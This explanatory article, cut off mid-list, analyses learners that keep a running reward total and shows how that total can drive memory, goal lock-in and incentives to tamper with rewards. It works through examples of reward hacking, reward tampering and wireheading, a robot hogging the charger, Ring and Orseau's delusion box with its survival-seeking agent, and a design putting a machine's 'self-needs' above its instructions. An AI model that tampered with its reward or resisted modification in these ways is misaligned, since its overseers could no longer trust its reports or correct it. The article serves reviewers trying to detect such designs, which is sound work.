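# Autonomous learners that accumulate reward: how a running total can steer memory and goals towards self-benefit, and how to detect it

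## What a reward-accumulating learner is

A reward-accumulating learner is a machine-learning system that stores a running total of the rewards it has received and uses that total to decide what to remember and which goals to pursue next. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to the results instead of copying examples. Such a learner could in principle work for long stretches with nobody setting its tasks. The worry is that memories of a rewarded goal make the learner more likely to choose that goal again, so it may drift towards whatever increases its total, whether or not its designer wanted that.

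### Reward, return and memory

A reward is a number that a learner receives after an action. The designer intends it to measure how good the outcome was. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with a recycling robot. At each step the robot can search for empty cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or return to its base to recharge. Its reward is the number of cans it collects. Searching collects more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and the robot needs rescuing if its battery runs out during a search. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on its situation, which here is whether its battery is high or low.

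A good policy has to look ahead. The quantity it tries to make large is the return, the sum of future rewards that a learner expects, usually with later rewards counted for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the battery is low. If the robot searches now, it picks up 2 cans, then runs out of battery and gets a penalty of 5 for needing rescue. Its return is 2 − 0.9 × 5, or −2.5. If it recharges first, it gets nothing now and 2 cans on each of the next two steps, for a return of 1.8 + 1.62, or 3.42, so it should recharge.

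The robot described so far does not need to remember particular events. Long-term memory is a store that outlasts the current task. In agents built on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, it is often a database separate from the model, whose parameters stay fixed. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of long-term memory, including semantic memory for general facts and episodic memory for past events, such as which plan failed. Episodic memory matters most here because an event can be stored with the reward it produced.

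Storing everything takes up space and slows searching, so many systems need a write gate, a rule that decides whether an experience goes into long-term memory. This rule is hard to write well. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the agent has to judge an experience before it knows which later tasks might need it, and that whatever it discards is gone for good. Letting reward control memory is attractive mainly because a record of what has led to reward in the past looks like an easy substitute for that missing knowledge.

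### The loop, step by step

In the full design, reward controls goals as well. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The learner acts in pursuit of its current goal.
2. It receives a reward.
3. It adds the reward to its running total, the sum of rewards already received, kept as a stored quantity for the whole learner or for each goal. The total sits in the reward record, which comprises the place where rewards and totals are stored and the code that updates it.
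4. The write gate takes the total as an input. If a goal has a large total, the gate lowers the bar for its episodes, so more of them enter long-term memory, each with its reward attached.
5. The goal selector, the rule that decides which goal the learner pursues next, adds up the stored rewards for each goal and gives each goal a chance in proportion to its share.
6. The learner acts again, on whichever goal came up.

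Suppose the recycling robot has two goals, clearing the canteen and clearing the workshop. By chance, it has made four trips to the canteen, collecting 10 cans each time, and one trip to the workshop, collecting 15. If all five episodes are in memory, the stored rewards total 40 for the canteen and 15 for the workshop. The selector therefore sends the robot to the canteen with probability 40/55, or about 73%, although the workshop yielded more cans per trip. This happens because the sum depends on how often the robot has tried a goal as well as how good the goal is. If the write gate also favours the canteen, later workshop trips that could correct this bias may never be stored.

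This process can end in lock-in, where early rewards fix later goals even when better goals are available. The exact form of the rules in steps 4 and 5 determines whether a lead like the canteen's grows, holds steady or fades, as the next section explains.

### Why past reward does not normally matter

A standard return-maximiser is driven by reward, but its choices do not depend on its score so far. If the robot with the low battery has already collected 400 cans, adding those to both options gives 397.5 for searching and 403.42 for recharging. The gap between the two stays the same. No action available now can change the 400, so past reward drops out of the comparison, as a sunk cost does.

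A related result holds during training. The policy gradient, a common method, makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that goes with it. OpenAI's *Extra Material* for its reinforcement learning course proves that the method should not reinforce an action for rewards that came before it. The proof splits the update into pairs of one action and one reward, and the pairs in which the reward came first average out to zero. This result is about how to train a policy, and the 400-can argument is about how a finished policy chooses, but both imply that earlier reward should play no part in judging a later action.

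However, if the robot earns a bonus on reaching 500 cans, the count does affect the best next action, because the robot can use it to work out how near that future reward is.

In a reward-accumulating learner, the running total affects behaviour because the designer has made other parts of the program use it. In the loop above, it influences memory and goal choice. It could also influence resources, as in runtimes (the software that hosts agents) that reward agents with budget and authority. If no part of the program reads the total, it has no effect on behaviour, however large it grows. A reviewer therefore first needs to find out which parts read it. Once any part does, a learner that plans ahead may also come to treat a larger total as useful for getting future reward, and the designer can no longer rely on the sunk-cost argument.

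### Hacking, tampering, wireheading and self-benefit

We can also use the recycling robot to distinguish four terms that people often confuse. Its designer wants a clean building and rewards the robot for each can that passes its counter.

Suppose the robot has learned to tip out its full sack and pick up the same cans again. The counter is working correctly, but the floor is no cleaner. This is an exploit, a way of getting reward without achieving what the designer wanted. Reward hacking means getting high reward through any exploit.

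Suppose instead that the robot can edit the file that holds its count, and adds a thousand to it. This is reward tampering, which is reward hacking by changing the process that computes, delivers or records reward. Wireheading is the extreme case of tampering, in which the learner drives its own reward signal directly. The robot would hold the signal at its maximum and no longer need to collect cans. The robot that tips out its sack is hacking but not tampering, because it doesn't change how its reward is computed, delivered or recorded.

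Self-benefit, which can overlap with these, is behaviour that raises the learner's own total, resources or continuation while undermining the designer's aim. The term doesn't imply that the learner has feelings. A robot benefits itself if it sits on the building's only charger with a full battery, so that the other robots run out of power and leave more cans for it. Its count is still accurate, because every can is real litter that it collected once.

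The distinctions matter because different checks catch different faults. Suppose a caretaker weighs the robot's sacks at a depot that the robot cannot enter. The weight is a verified outcome, meaning a result checked by something the learner does not control. If the robot has been re-collecting cans, editing the file or driving the signal, the weight will be lower than the count suggests. But the weight will match the count for the robot on the charger, and the caretaker would have to look at the whole building to find that problem.

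None of this requires the learner to seek reward. A learner seeks reward when it chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded, not merely because past reward shaped its behavior. The robot that keeps returning to the canteen may do so only because the selector's calculation favors going there. It could become locked in without representing reward as something to pursue.

### A controller for memory and learning: System M

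Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) present a prominent recent blueprint for self-directed learning in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They object that engineers now do a model's learning for it, by choosing the data and fixing the order of the training stages, and they propose handing this work to the machine. In their design, System A learns by observation, for instance by predicting what comes next in a video. System B learns by acting and receiving reward. A controller, System M, directs both.

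System M takes in a few summary signals and opens or closes the paths that connect the senses, System A, System B and an episodic memory. It does not process images or motor commands itself. It can set the two learning systems to learn or only to perform, replay old episodes to them, and supply them with targets or internal rewards. It can therefore influence memory and, through the targets, something close to goals.

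Its inputs include signs of how well learning is going, such as prediction error and uncertainty, and built-in detectors for important things in the surroundings, such as a direct gaze. An agent with a body would add bodily signals such as energy level or pain. None of these is a reward total. Energy level is the closest, since it is a stored quantity that depends on what the agent has done. But charging a full battery achieves nothing, whereas a running total has no natural ceiling.

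The routing rule is also fixed for the agent's lifetime, so the rewards the agent receives cannot change it. This gives only partial protection, because the rule itself could be selected for accumulating reward. Dupoux and colleagues would tune the rule through an outer process that simulates many lifetimes and scores each agent at the end of its life, using a fitness function that the engineers supply. If the engineers chose lifetime reward as the score, the process would favour routing rules that accumulate reward, even though System M contained no running total.

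The three researchers see a danger of this general kind. They observe that animals evolved to reproduce, but from day to day follow internal signals that stand in for that end, such as those that drive play and exploration. When the signals no longer fit the surroundings, the result can be addiction or self-harm, and artificial agents that rely on similar proxies may have analogous weaknesses. The researchers also warn that more autonomy makes it harder to guarantee that a system keeps to its intended objectives, and they suggest auditing System M and keeping the ability to intervene in it. They argue by analogy and have no experiment to support the argument, since the system doesn't exist yet. They call the architecture a conceptual sketch and think that fully autonomous, broad learners are probably decades away.

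### Memories that carry a value

Working systems are further along with one part of the loop, the attachment of reward to memories. Early agent memories ranked their entries by fixed rules, typically similarity to the current query, as *MemQ* (2026) recounts. Newer ones learn from results. In *MemRL* (2026) every stored experience has a value, Q. When the agent retrieves an experience and then finishes a task, the system moves that experience's Q towards the reward, and it writes a summary of the new attempt back into memory with a starting value of its own. A common form of the update is

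new Q = old Q + α(reward − old Q),

where α sets the size of the step. This is a moving average and not a sum, and the difference is large. In the canteen example an average would settle near 10 for the canteen and 15 for the workshop, and the workshop would win. Under a running total the canteen wins because the robot has been there more often.

Averages can also misstate a memory's value, a problem that *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the memory-reward trap. An agent usually retrieves several memories at once, and the reward for the task goes to all of them. Suppose a memory is useless, and the agent would succeed on 60% of tasks with or without it. If the agent happens to retrieve it mostly on easy tasks, or alongside a memory that helps, its recorded success rate may be 80%. Its estimated value then rises, so the agent retrieves it more often and keeps crediting it for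 successes it did not cause.

More data will not fix this. Yang and colleagues split the error in a memory's value into a part due to chance, which shrinks with every retrieval, and a part due to misplaced credit, which does not. In their experiments, making the agent try neglected memories more often gave feedback to more entries but lowered task performance. They instead keep only four slots for each task, two for successes and two for failures, and replace the contents as new evidence comes in. The resulting system beat the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points across three benchmarks, with a memory 84% smaller. This is good evidence that a small memory whose contents are regularly replaced can work well, but the method does not correct the credit. A reviewer should still expect any reward-valued memory to contain some entries that get credit without helping.

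In *AdMem* (2026), the reward comes from inside the system. Before acting, the agent predicts the result. A separate critic then compares the prediction with the actual result and awards 1 or 0. This is useful where the environment supplies no score, but the agent can predict correctly without achieving what the designer wanted.

These values mostly affect which memories the agent retrieves. Systems that decide which memories to store tend to use other signals. *D-MEM* (2026) scores each incoming remark by reward prediction error, roughly the gap between the reward a system expected and the one it got. It stores nothing if the score is below 0.3, makes a simple note if it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and also reorganises related memories if it is higher. In *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026), a robot keeps the moments that are most surprising to it, without using reward. It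 kept 1.7% of its video frames and answered 79.6% of questions about its travels correctly, compared with 76.1% when it saved the same amount at fixed intervals or at random.

A gate that stores what is surprising works against the loop described above, because a goal that gives the same reward every time stops being surprising and leaves few new memories. Under a running total, the same goal would leave more and more. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by training a gate to predict how much better the system will answer later questions with a given fact than without it, minus a penalty for storage. This prediction is much closer to what a designer wants to know than any tally of past success.

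### From reward to goals

The link from reward to goals dates back to at least 1997, when Corbacho described algorithms that stored sensory states associated with high reward, or with the anticipation of it, so that the agent could seek them out later, according to *Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) defines a goal more generally as an abstraction of reward, a description of the kind of state that tends to bring it. The paper also requires that a goal be something an agent can finish. Merely increasing reward is therefore not a goal in this narrow sense, since a learner trying to enlarge its total would never finish.

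Two designs come close to combining the parts. *A New Solution and Concrete Implementation Steps for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chen, Zeng and Chen, 2025) describes a machine that stores every input and gives each record a memory value. The value grows when later inputs activate the record and otherwise fades until the system deletes the record. When the machine predicts a large reward or punishment, it gives more attention to related inputs, which strengthens memory. Its planner then searches memory for paths that lead to reward and away from punishment. Chen and colleagues call the reinforcement of recurring patterns a positive cycle and concede that an established way of thinking will take a long time to forget, which fairly describes lock-in.

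Punishment raises attention just as reward does, so the memory value reflects how often something recurs and how much seems to be at stake, not a running total of reward. The only demonstration is a toy program that sees handwritten digits and may name them or keep silent. Silence brings a scolding, each answer uses some simulated power, and naming a 7 brings a smiling face and a recharge. The program comes to favour 7s. Chen and colleagues give no figures and say they lacked the resources to build the planner they had in mind.

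In their scheme, the machine pursues its "self-needs", and the tasks that people set are "by-products" of that pursuit. They consider this safer than a single external objective, because the machine would weigh all its known rewards and punishments, including those tied to learned values, and because people could read its memory. Readable memory is an advantage for anyone reviewing such a system. The argument about weighing rewards assumes that the learned values are right. Where they are wrong, the design puts the machine's needs ahead of its instructions.

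The closest match is Sophia (Sun, Hong and Zhang, 2025), a layer of software around a language model. A single controller sets the next goal, the internal reward for that goal, and the weight of internal against external reward. Sophia saves successful lines of reasoning in memory for reuse. During a 36-hour run in a simulated browser, its first-attempt success on hard tasks rose from 20% to 60%. In one six-hour stretch when the simulated user was idle, it carried out 13 tasks, all of which it had set itself. This was a small pilot with one agent and no trials that removed one component at a time, so it is unclear which component produced the gain. The more troubling feature for a reviewer is that the same controller sets both the goal and the internal reward for it, though a separate verifier reports whether each web task succeeded.

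Sophia also has a quantity that Sun and colleagues call total reward, which combines internal and external reward at one moment. Sophia's reasoning layer is described as learning to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards over future steps, which is a return in the ordinary sense, but the design stores no sum of the rewards already received. Some of these designs value memories by reward and some derive goals from reward, but none uses one accumulated sum to govern both. Older kinds of program may come closer, such as classifier systems, in which rules gain strength from past payoffs. But the full loop, in which one running total controls both the write gate and the goal selector, is best treated as a stylised composite of parts that exist separately.

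## Calculating whether the loop will run away

A reviewer can work out much of what the loop will do before anyone runs it. The calculation needs the average reward for each goal, the fraction of each goal's episodes that the write gate stores, and the rule that turns stored reward into a choice. Give each goal g a credit, C_g, which is the sum of its stored rewards. The credits add up to the learner's total, and the selector described earlier picks goal g with probability

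C_g / (sum of all credits).

*The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this rule to Harley's 1981 work on evolutionary games and to Roth and Erev's 1995 work in economics. In *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, Pemantle and Skyrms connect the rule to Herrnstein's matching law in psychology, which holds that people and animals choose an action in proportion to the rewards it has brought them so far.

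### When the goals pay the same

Suppose two goals each start with one unit of credit, and every choice earns one more unit for the chosen goal. This is Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this for ever. The share of red balls settles down, but to a different value in each run. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the central result that, with this start, the final share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a final share near 3% is as likely as one near 50%.

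After two draws, zero, one and two reds are equally likely. The chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, and the chance of two blacks is the same. Red then black has a chance of 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6, and so does black then red, so the chance of one of each is also 1/3. In general, after n draws, each of the n + 1 possible numbers of reds has probability 1/(n + 1).

One of two identical goals therefore ends up with more than 90% of the choices in one run out of five. If each goal starts with ten units of credit instead of one, the chance of this is below 1 in 100,000. If each starts with one unit but every reward is worth ten, it happens in about four runs out of five. A reviewer should compare the starting credit with the size of a typical reward.

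All this assumes that rewards stay about the same size, but they might grow if, for example, a learner with a larger total gets a larger budget and uses it to earn more reward. Pemantle gives an exact condition for this case, assuming both goals give the same reward at any given moment. The condition uses each reward as a fraction of the total just before it. If the squares of these fractions add up to infinity, one goal's share of the choices tends to 100%. A learner whose every reward equals 1% of its total meets this condition, because the sum grows by 0.0001 at every step without end.

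### When one goal pays slightly more

Suppose goal A is useful and yields a reward of 1.0, while goal B is self-serving and yields 1.2. B might be the robot's habit of occupying the only charger. Each goal starts with ten records worth 1 each, so both credits are 10. The calculation below is illustrative and uses average growth rates instead of random draws.

At each step A's credit grows on average by 1.0 × C_A/(C_A + C_B), and B's by 1.2 × C_B/(C_A + C_B). In percentage terms, B's credit therefore always grows 1.2 times as fast as A's, which gives

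C_B/10 = (C_A/10)^1.2.

B gets 90% of the choices when its credit is nine times A's. Putting C_B = 9C_A into the formula gives (C_A/10)^0.2 = 9, so C_A/10 = 9⁵ = 59,049. A's credit is then about 590,000 and B's about 5.31 million. Reaching those credits takes about 590,000 choices of A and 4.43 million choices of B (5.31 million/1.2), or about 5 million steps in all.

*A note on Pólya urns* (Janson, 2025) derives the same growth law without averaging. Janson gives each ball a timer that goes off after a random time, and adds new balls of the same colour when it does. The colours then grow independently, each exponentially at a rate set by its reward. The share of the colour with the higher reward is certain to approach 1, even if the other colour leads for a while.

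Janson's limits also show that 5 million steps is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, though a reviewer can trust the direction of the drift. Each colour's growth is multiplied by a random factor that depends mostly on the first few draws, and a small early difference takes a very long time to overcome when the payoffs are so close. In more than a third of runs, the actual number of steps would be over ten times larger or smaller than 5 million.

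The same calculation applies to the robot that had a credit of 40 for the canteen and 15 for the workshop. The canteen gives a reward of 10 per trip and the workshop 15, so the workshop's credit grows 1.5 times as fast in percentage terms. Without a gate and with proportional choice, the workshop catches up after about 42 more trips, and the canteen's lucky lead disappears. If the rewards had been equal, the lead would on average have stayed the same.

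### What the write gate does to the speed

We can add a write gate to the example of goals A and B that stores an experience only if its reward is at least the average of those already stored. All twenty records are worth 1 at the start, so A's reward of 1.0 just passes. The first B record, worth 1.2, raises the average to 21.2/21, or about 1.01, and the gate never stores another A episode after that. It always stores B episodes, because the average cannot rise above 1.2.

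A's credit now stays at 10, and B reaches 90% of choices when its own credit is 90. At each step B's credit grows on average by 1.2 × C_B/(C_B + 10). Turning this round gives the number of steps per unit of credit, and adding it up from 10 to 90 gives

steps = (80 + 10 ln 9)/1.2 ≈ 85.

The learner chooses B in about 67 of these steps. In the other 18 it chooses A and gets the reward, but keeps no record of the episode. In half of all runs, the learner records at least one A episode before its first B episode. Each of these A episodes adds roughly ten steps, which hardly matters next to 5 million.

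The payoffs are the same in both versions, so the gate alone accounts for the difference. Changing B's reward while keeping A's at 1.0 shows how little the size of the gap matters once the gate is in place:

| B's reward | Steps to 90% without the gate | Steps to 90% with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | more than 10⁹⁷ | 101 |
| 1.1 | about 320 billion | 93 |
| 1.2 | about 5 million | 85 |
| 1.5 | about 5,650 | 68 |
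| 2.0 | 480 | 51 |

With the gate, an exploit that yields 1% extra reward takes over in about a hundred steps, whereas without the gate it is harmless on any timescale that matters. Even an exploit that doubles the reward takes over more slowly without the gate than the 1% exploit does with it.

Real gates rarely discard all of A's episodes, because rewards vary and some will exceed the threshold. The calculation still works if the reviewer replaces each goal's reward with its effective reward, which is the fraction of its episodes that the gate stores times the average reward of those stored episodes. B's credit then grows as A's credit raised to a power, which is B's effective reward divided by A's. Suppose the gate stores every B episode but discards one A episode in ten. A's effective reward is 0.9, the power rises from 1.2 to 1.33, and B reaches 90% after about 63,000 steps. If the gate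 discards half of A's episodes, B reaches 90% after only about 430 steps. Each goal's storage rate is therefore the first number to ask the designer for.

The gate makes the learner commit almost at once to whichever goal brings more reward, whether or not that goal is self-serving. If A gave a reward of 1.2 and B gave 1.0, the learner would lock in A, the useful goal, just as fast. Any mistake in the reward therefore becomes a mistake in nearly everything the learner does.

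An experiment on language models supports the view that gates deserve more attention than rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied self-play training, in which a model writes small programming problems and learns by solving them. The gate admitted a problem only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate on, the model's accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when it was rewarded only for agreeing with its own other answers. With the gate off, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward tested, including one that checked answers against the program's actual output.

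Pu and colleagues found that the agreement reward favoured bad data instead of filtering it out. The reward was higher on corrupted problems because the model could most easily agree with itself on those. When the gate let through only 5% of the problems it should have rejected, the gap between reward and true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. However, in a simpler language whose programs always gave one definite output, rewards based on the true answer did not cause a collapse even without the gate. This gate also tested whether a problem was sound, while the gate in the two-goal example tests only whether a reward was large. The experiment therefore shows that a gate can decide the outcome, but it gives no reason to trust one that sorts by reward.

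### When choice is steeper than proportional

Many selectors choose the leading goal with a probability greater than its share of credit. A simple version weights each goal by C_g^β, where β is above 1. With β = 2, a goal with twice the credit of another is four times as likely to be chosen.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, show when such a rule produces a monopoly, in which one option wins every choice from some point on. The result depends on the sum 1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + …, where F(k) is the weight of an option that has been chosen k times. A monopoly is certain if this sum is finite for at least one option, and never happens if it is infinite for all of them. Proportional choice gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Squaring gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which adds up to about 1.64, and any other power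 above 1 also gives a finite sum.

Under proportional choice, the fittest option always comes to dominate, but under a steeper power the winner is random, and every option that meets the condition has some chance of winning. The economist Brian Arthur used models of this kind in the 1980s to explain how an inferior technology can capture a market. Pemantle gives VHS and Betamax as an example of the contests Arthur had in mind.

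A reviewer can compare the goals by multiplying each one's reward by C_g^(β − 1). The goal with the larger result is the one whose credit is growing faster in percentage terms. With β = 1, only the rewards count, so the workshop's credit grows faster, since its reward is 15 and the canteen's is 10. With β = 2 and the same records and rewards, the canteen scores 10 × 40 = 400 and the workshop 15 × 15 = 225, so the canteen pulls further ahead and the robot will probably stay with it for good.

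Softmax, a common selection rule, is steeper still. It makes the chance of choosing a goal proportional to e^(bC_g), where b sets how strongly the rule favours the leading goal. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that under exponential rules with large starting totals, the starting lead determines which option wins, regardless of fitness. In the two-goal example with b = 1, both goals are equally likely to be chosen first. The chosen goal then has a 73% (A) or 77% (B) chance of being chosen again, and its lead soon becomes overwhelming. B would win only slightly more than half of the runs, and the rest would lock in A.

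A reviewer should check whether the softmax takes average or summed rewards as its input. Averages are much safer because they do not grow with repetition. If goals A and B have average rewards of 1.0 and 1.2, B gets about 55% of the choices, and that share stays the same. Sums can make the loop run away. In the extreme case, winner-takes-all selection on a sum, the goal that leads after the first step keeps the lead forever. Pemantle and Skyrms report that most softmax-type rules can trap a learner in a subset of its actions, and that forgetting old rewards can do so too.

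Under a steep rule, a long stretch of sensible choices in the early logs does not show that the rule is safe. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) analyses cases in which a monopoly sets in late. If the eventual winner's feedback is much steeper than the loser's, the loser typically wins most of the early steps until the monopoly begins suddenly, after which the loser never wins again.

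### When the learner must explore

Designers often require a minimum rate of exploration, ε (epsilon), which is the probability that the learner ignores its credits and picks a goal at random. How well this works depends on the other two rules.

With equal payoffs, proportional choice and no gate, any amount of exploration eventually brings the goals back to an even split. The same thing happens in Friedman's urn, where each draw also adds a few balls of the colour not drawn. The split evens out even when each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, which Pemantle remarks many people find hard to believe. But the return can be extremely slow. On average, a lead shrinks in proportion to n^(−ε), where n is the number of steps and ε is the exploration rate. At 10% exploration, halving a lead takes about a thousand times as many steps as the learner has already taken.

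With payoffs of 1.0 and 1.2 and no gate, 10% exploration stops B from taking over, and B's share of choices settles at about 77%. With the gate, the same exploration has little effect. The learner still tries A occasionally, but the gate discards the result each time, so A's credit never grows and exploration cannot correct the learner's memory. B passes 90% after about 160 steps instead of 85, then rises towards 95%, the maximum the exploration rule allows.

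Exploration is also less effective at keeping choices balanced when choice depends steeply on credit. With two equally rewarded goals, an even split is stable only if the exploration rate ε is greater than 1 − 1/β. If credits are squared (β = 2), the learner must explore on more than half of all steps. If it explored on only 10% of steps, the leading goal would keep about 95% of the choices.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, found thresholds of this sort in a method that trains a language model on problems without known answers. The method rewards an answer for agreeing with the model's other answers, so popular answers become more popular. They added a term that pulls the model towards spreading its choices evenly over n possible answers. For one version of the reward, they proved that the model always ends up committed to one answer if the term's strength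 is below 1/n, and always stays spread out if it is above n/(4(n − 1)). For ten answers, these limits are 0.10 and 0.28, and between them the outcome depends on the starting point.

In that middle range, prevention takes the least exploration early on. If the other nine answers are equally likely, an exploration strength of about 0.18 is enough when the leading answer has 20% of the probability, but the model needs about 0.27 when the leader has 40%. These strengths are weights in a training objective, so a reviewer cannot read them as exploration rates for a goal selector. A bonus for rare answers also had to be two to three times as strong when the training algorithm added it after rescaling the rewards.

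Hwang and Hwang also proved that exploration which treats all answers alike leaves their order unchanged, so it can keep a correct answer available but cannot make it overtake a popular wrong one. In their test on mathematics problems, the bonus kept more correct answers among the model's samples but lowered its accuracy on a single try. Exploration similarly keeps the useful goal within reach for a reward-accumulating learner, but something else has to establish that this goal is better.

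### When learning cannot cancel the error

In the urn, credit grows because nothing is ever subtracted from it. Neuroscience has a well-known model of what happens when an ordinary learning rule loses its power to subtract. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, began with temporal-difference learning, in which a learner keeps an estimate V(S) of the return it can expect from each situation S. When it moves from S to a new situation S′, it calculates an error, δ (delta):

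δ = γ^d [R(S′) + V(S′)] − V(S).

R(S′) is the reward on arrival, γ is the discount factor and d is the time spent in S. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(S). If things went better than expected, V(S) rises, and the next error is smaller. Once V(S) predicts the reward correctly, δ is zero and learning stops. Many neuroscientists think bursts of dopamine carry this error signal.

Cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine directly. Redish represented this with an extra term, D(S′):

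δ = max{ γ^d [R(S′) + V(S′)] − V(S) + D(S′), D(S′) }.

The "max" keeps the error from ever falling below D, so V(S) rises after every dose, however high it already is. If the equation merely added D, the drug would act like a slightly larger reward, and V(S) would rise by a corresponding amount and stop. In one simulation Redish set the reward to 1.0 and D to only 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, each dose would add at least 0.0025 to V(S), and a thousand doses would add at least 2.5.

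A running total has a simpler form of the same flaw. Unlike the moving average used in some agent memories, it never subtracts the reward the learner already expected, so the thousandth identical success adds as much as the first.

In Redish's model, the simulated learner still switches from the drug to another reward if that reward is large enough, but the reward needed gets larger as the drug's value grows with experience. This fits evidence that people choose cocaine less often when the alternative is more money. The model also accounts for why drug use falls less than other consumption when prices rise. An ordinary reward stops producing a dopamine burst once a cue predicts it. The model's most distinctive prediction is that a drug keeps producing one, so an experienced user should show two bursts, one at the cue and one at the drug. Recordings from rats trained to take cocaine showed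 both. *Disordered gambling*, a later review, accepts this evidence from animals but calls the tests in humans more equivocal.

The same review objects that the model implies that only drugs can cause addiction, since only they supply D from outside, whereas people also become addicted to gambling. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) addresses a different gap, which is that a single inflated value does not easily explain why many addicts know that the drug is bad for them and want to stop. In this theory, drugs distort low-level habits while the value the person places on the drug after reflection stays low. Redish later took a broader view, and *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) treats addiction as a family of different failures in decision-making.

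In the 2004 paper, Redish himself called it "highly unlikely" that values in a brain increase without bound, because the body compensates for repeated doses. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulated behaviour was much the same. So the unlimited growth is probably wrong as biology, and the model can produce compulsive choice without it. A stored total, however, does grow without limit unless the designer adds a cap. A selector that uses only shares of credit would not avoid the problem, because when values are rescaled to a fixed sum, the runaway value drives all the others to zero, according to Redish's 2021 chapter.

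## Judging whether the learner has a reason to tamper with its reward

The calculations so far rely on an accurate reward record. A learner that can plan might find that it would get more reward by changing the record than by acting honestly. Before the learner misbehaves, a reviewer can judge from its design whether it has a reason to tamper by asking what it tries to increase, what it can affect and what it can foresee.

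### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that every observation passes through before it reaches an agent. The box changes nothing at first, but the agent can program it to alter the observations. The agents are idealised. They consider every environment that a computer program could produce, weigh each by its plausibility, and pick the action with the highest expected value. No real machine could do this, but the thought experiment shows where unlimited planning ability would lead.

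Ring and Orseau compared four agents with different aims:

- The reward-learning agent maximises reward. Reward is part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum, 1, at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent tries to observe a particular result as soon as possible. It uses the box if faking the observations takes fewer steps than earning them.
- The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation. It programs the box to show a sequence that is easy to predict.
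- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many theories about its surroundings as it can. Faked observations teach it nothing about the world outside, so it does not keep using the box.

For the reward-learning agent, they also worked out how sure it has to be that the box exists. Let p be that probability, and let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects if there is a box and it works honestly. Using the box gives it at least p × 1. Working honestly gives it at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, on the generous assumption that honest work in a world without a box would earn full reward. The box is the better choice once

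p > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.5 on average will therefore use the box by the time it is 67% sure, and one that earns 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure.

These thresholds are high because reward cannot exceed 1, but a stored total usually has no such limit. If the agent could write in a reward of M while honest rewards stayed at 1 or below, the threshold would, by the same reasoning, be p > 1/(M + 1 − r̄). With M at 1,000 and an average of 0.5, a chance of one in a thousand would be enough. Capping the rewards that the record accepts therefore reduces the incentive to tamper as well as limiting the damage.

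Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program, so that the agent could in effect die. In the case they analysed, the reward-learning agent either stays intact and gets a reward of 1 from its box at every step, or turns into a "simpleton" that gets 0. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. The reward-learning agent can also falsify its reward without changing its other observations, so it still sees threats coming, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves to use the box.

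The paper ends by recommending the knowledge-seeking agent for general AI. That is not much help to a designer with a task in mind, because an agent that only wants to learn has no reason to collect cans either. But the result for the reward-learning agent does not depend on the details of the box. It needs four premises:

1. The learner chooses actions for their expected effect on a recorded quantity, such as its reward or its running total.
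2. Some of its actions could change that record, or the information that feeds it, without doing the task.
3. The learner can predict that they would.
4. Over the period it plans for, it expects more from tampering than from honest work, after allowing for effort and for the risk that someone stops it.

If all four conditions hold, tampering is the best plan by the learner's own measure, even if it fully understands what the designer wanted. The thought experiment assumes all four, but in a real design each has to be established separately, and the argument fails if any one is false.

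### Drawing the diagram

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams to look for a learner's incentives to tamper with its reward. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision, a diamond for the quantity the learner maximises, and a circle for anything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond shows that one thing can affect another. An arrow into a square shows what the learner knows when it decides.

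The learner can have a reason to influence something in the diagram only if it lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a diamond. Such a path does not prove that the learner has this reason, because an arrow only means that an influence is possible.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Two numbers, each either +1 or −1, set the reward for a diamond and for a rock. They start the wrong way round, so the agent earns reward for rocks. If it visits the square where the user stands, the user corrects them, but the agent can also flip each number itself by stepping on it. A standard reward-maximiser does best by setting both to +1 and pushing both diamonds and rocks into the goal area. In a second version, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its own camera. It then does best by covering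 the whole view with fake diamonds and going to the goal area.

For the recycling robot with a running total, four paths lead from an action to the total:

- action → cleaner floor → can counter → reward → total, which is the path the designer intended;
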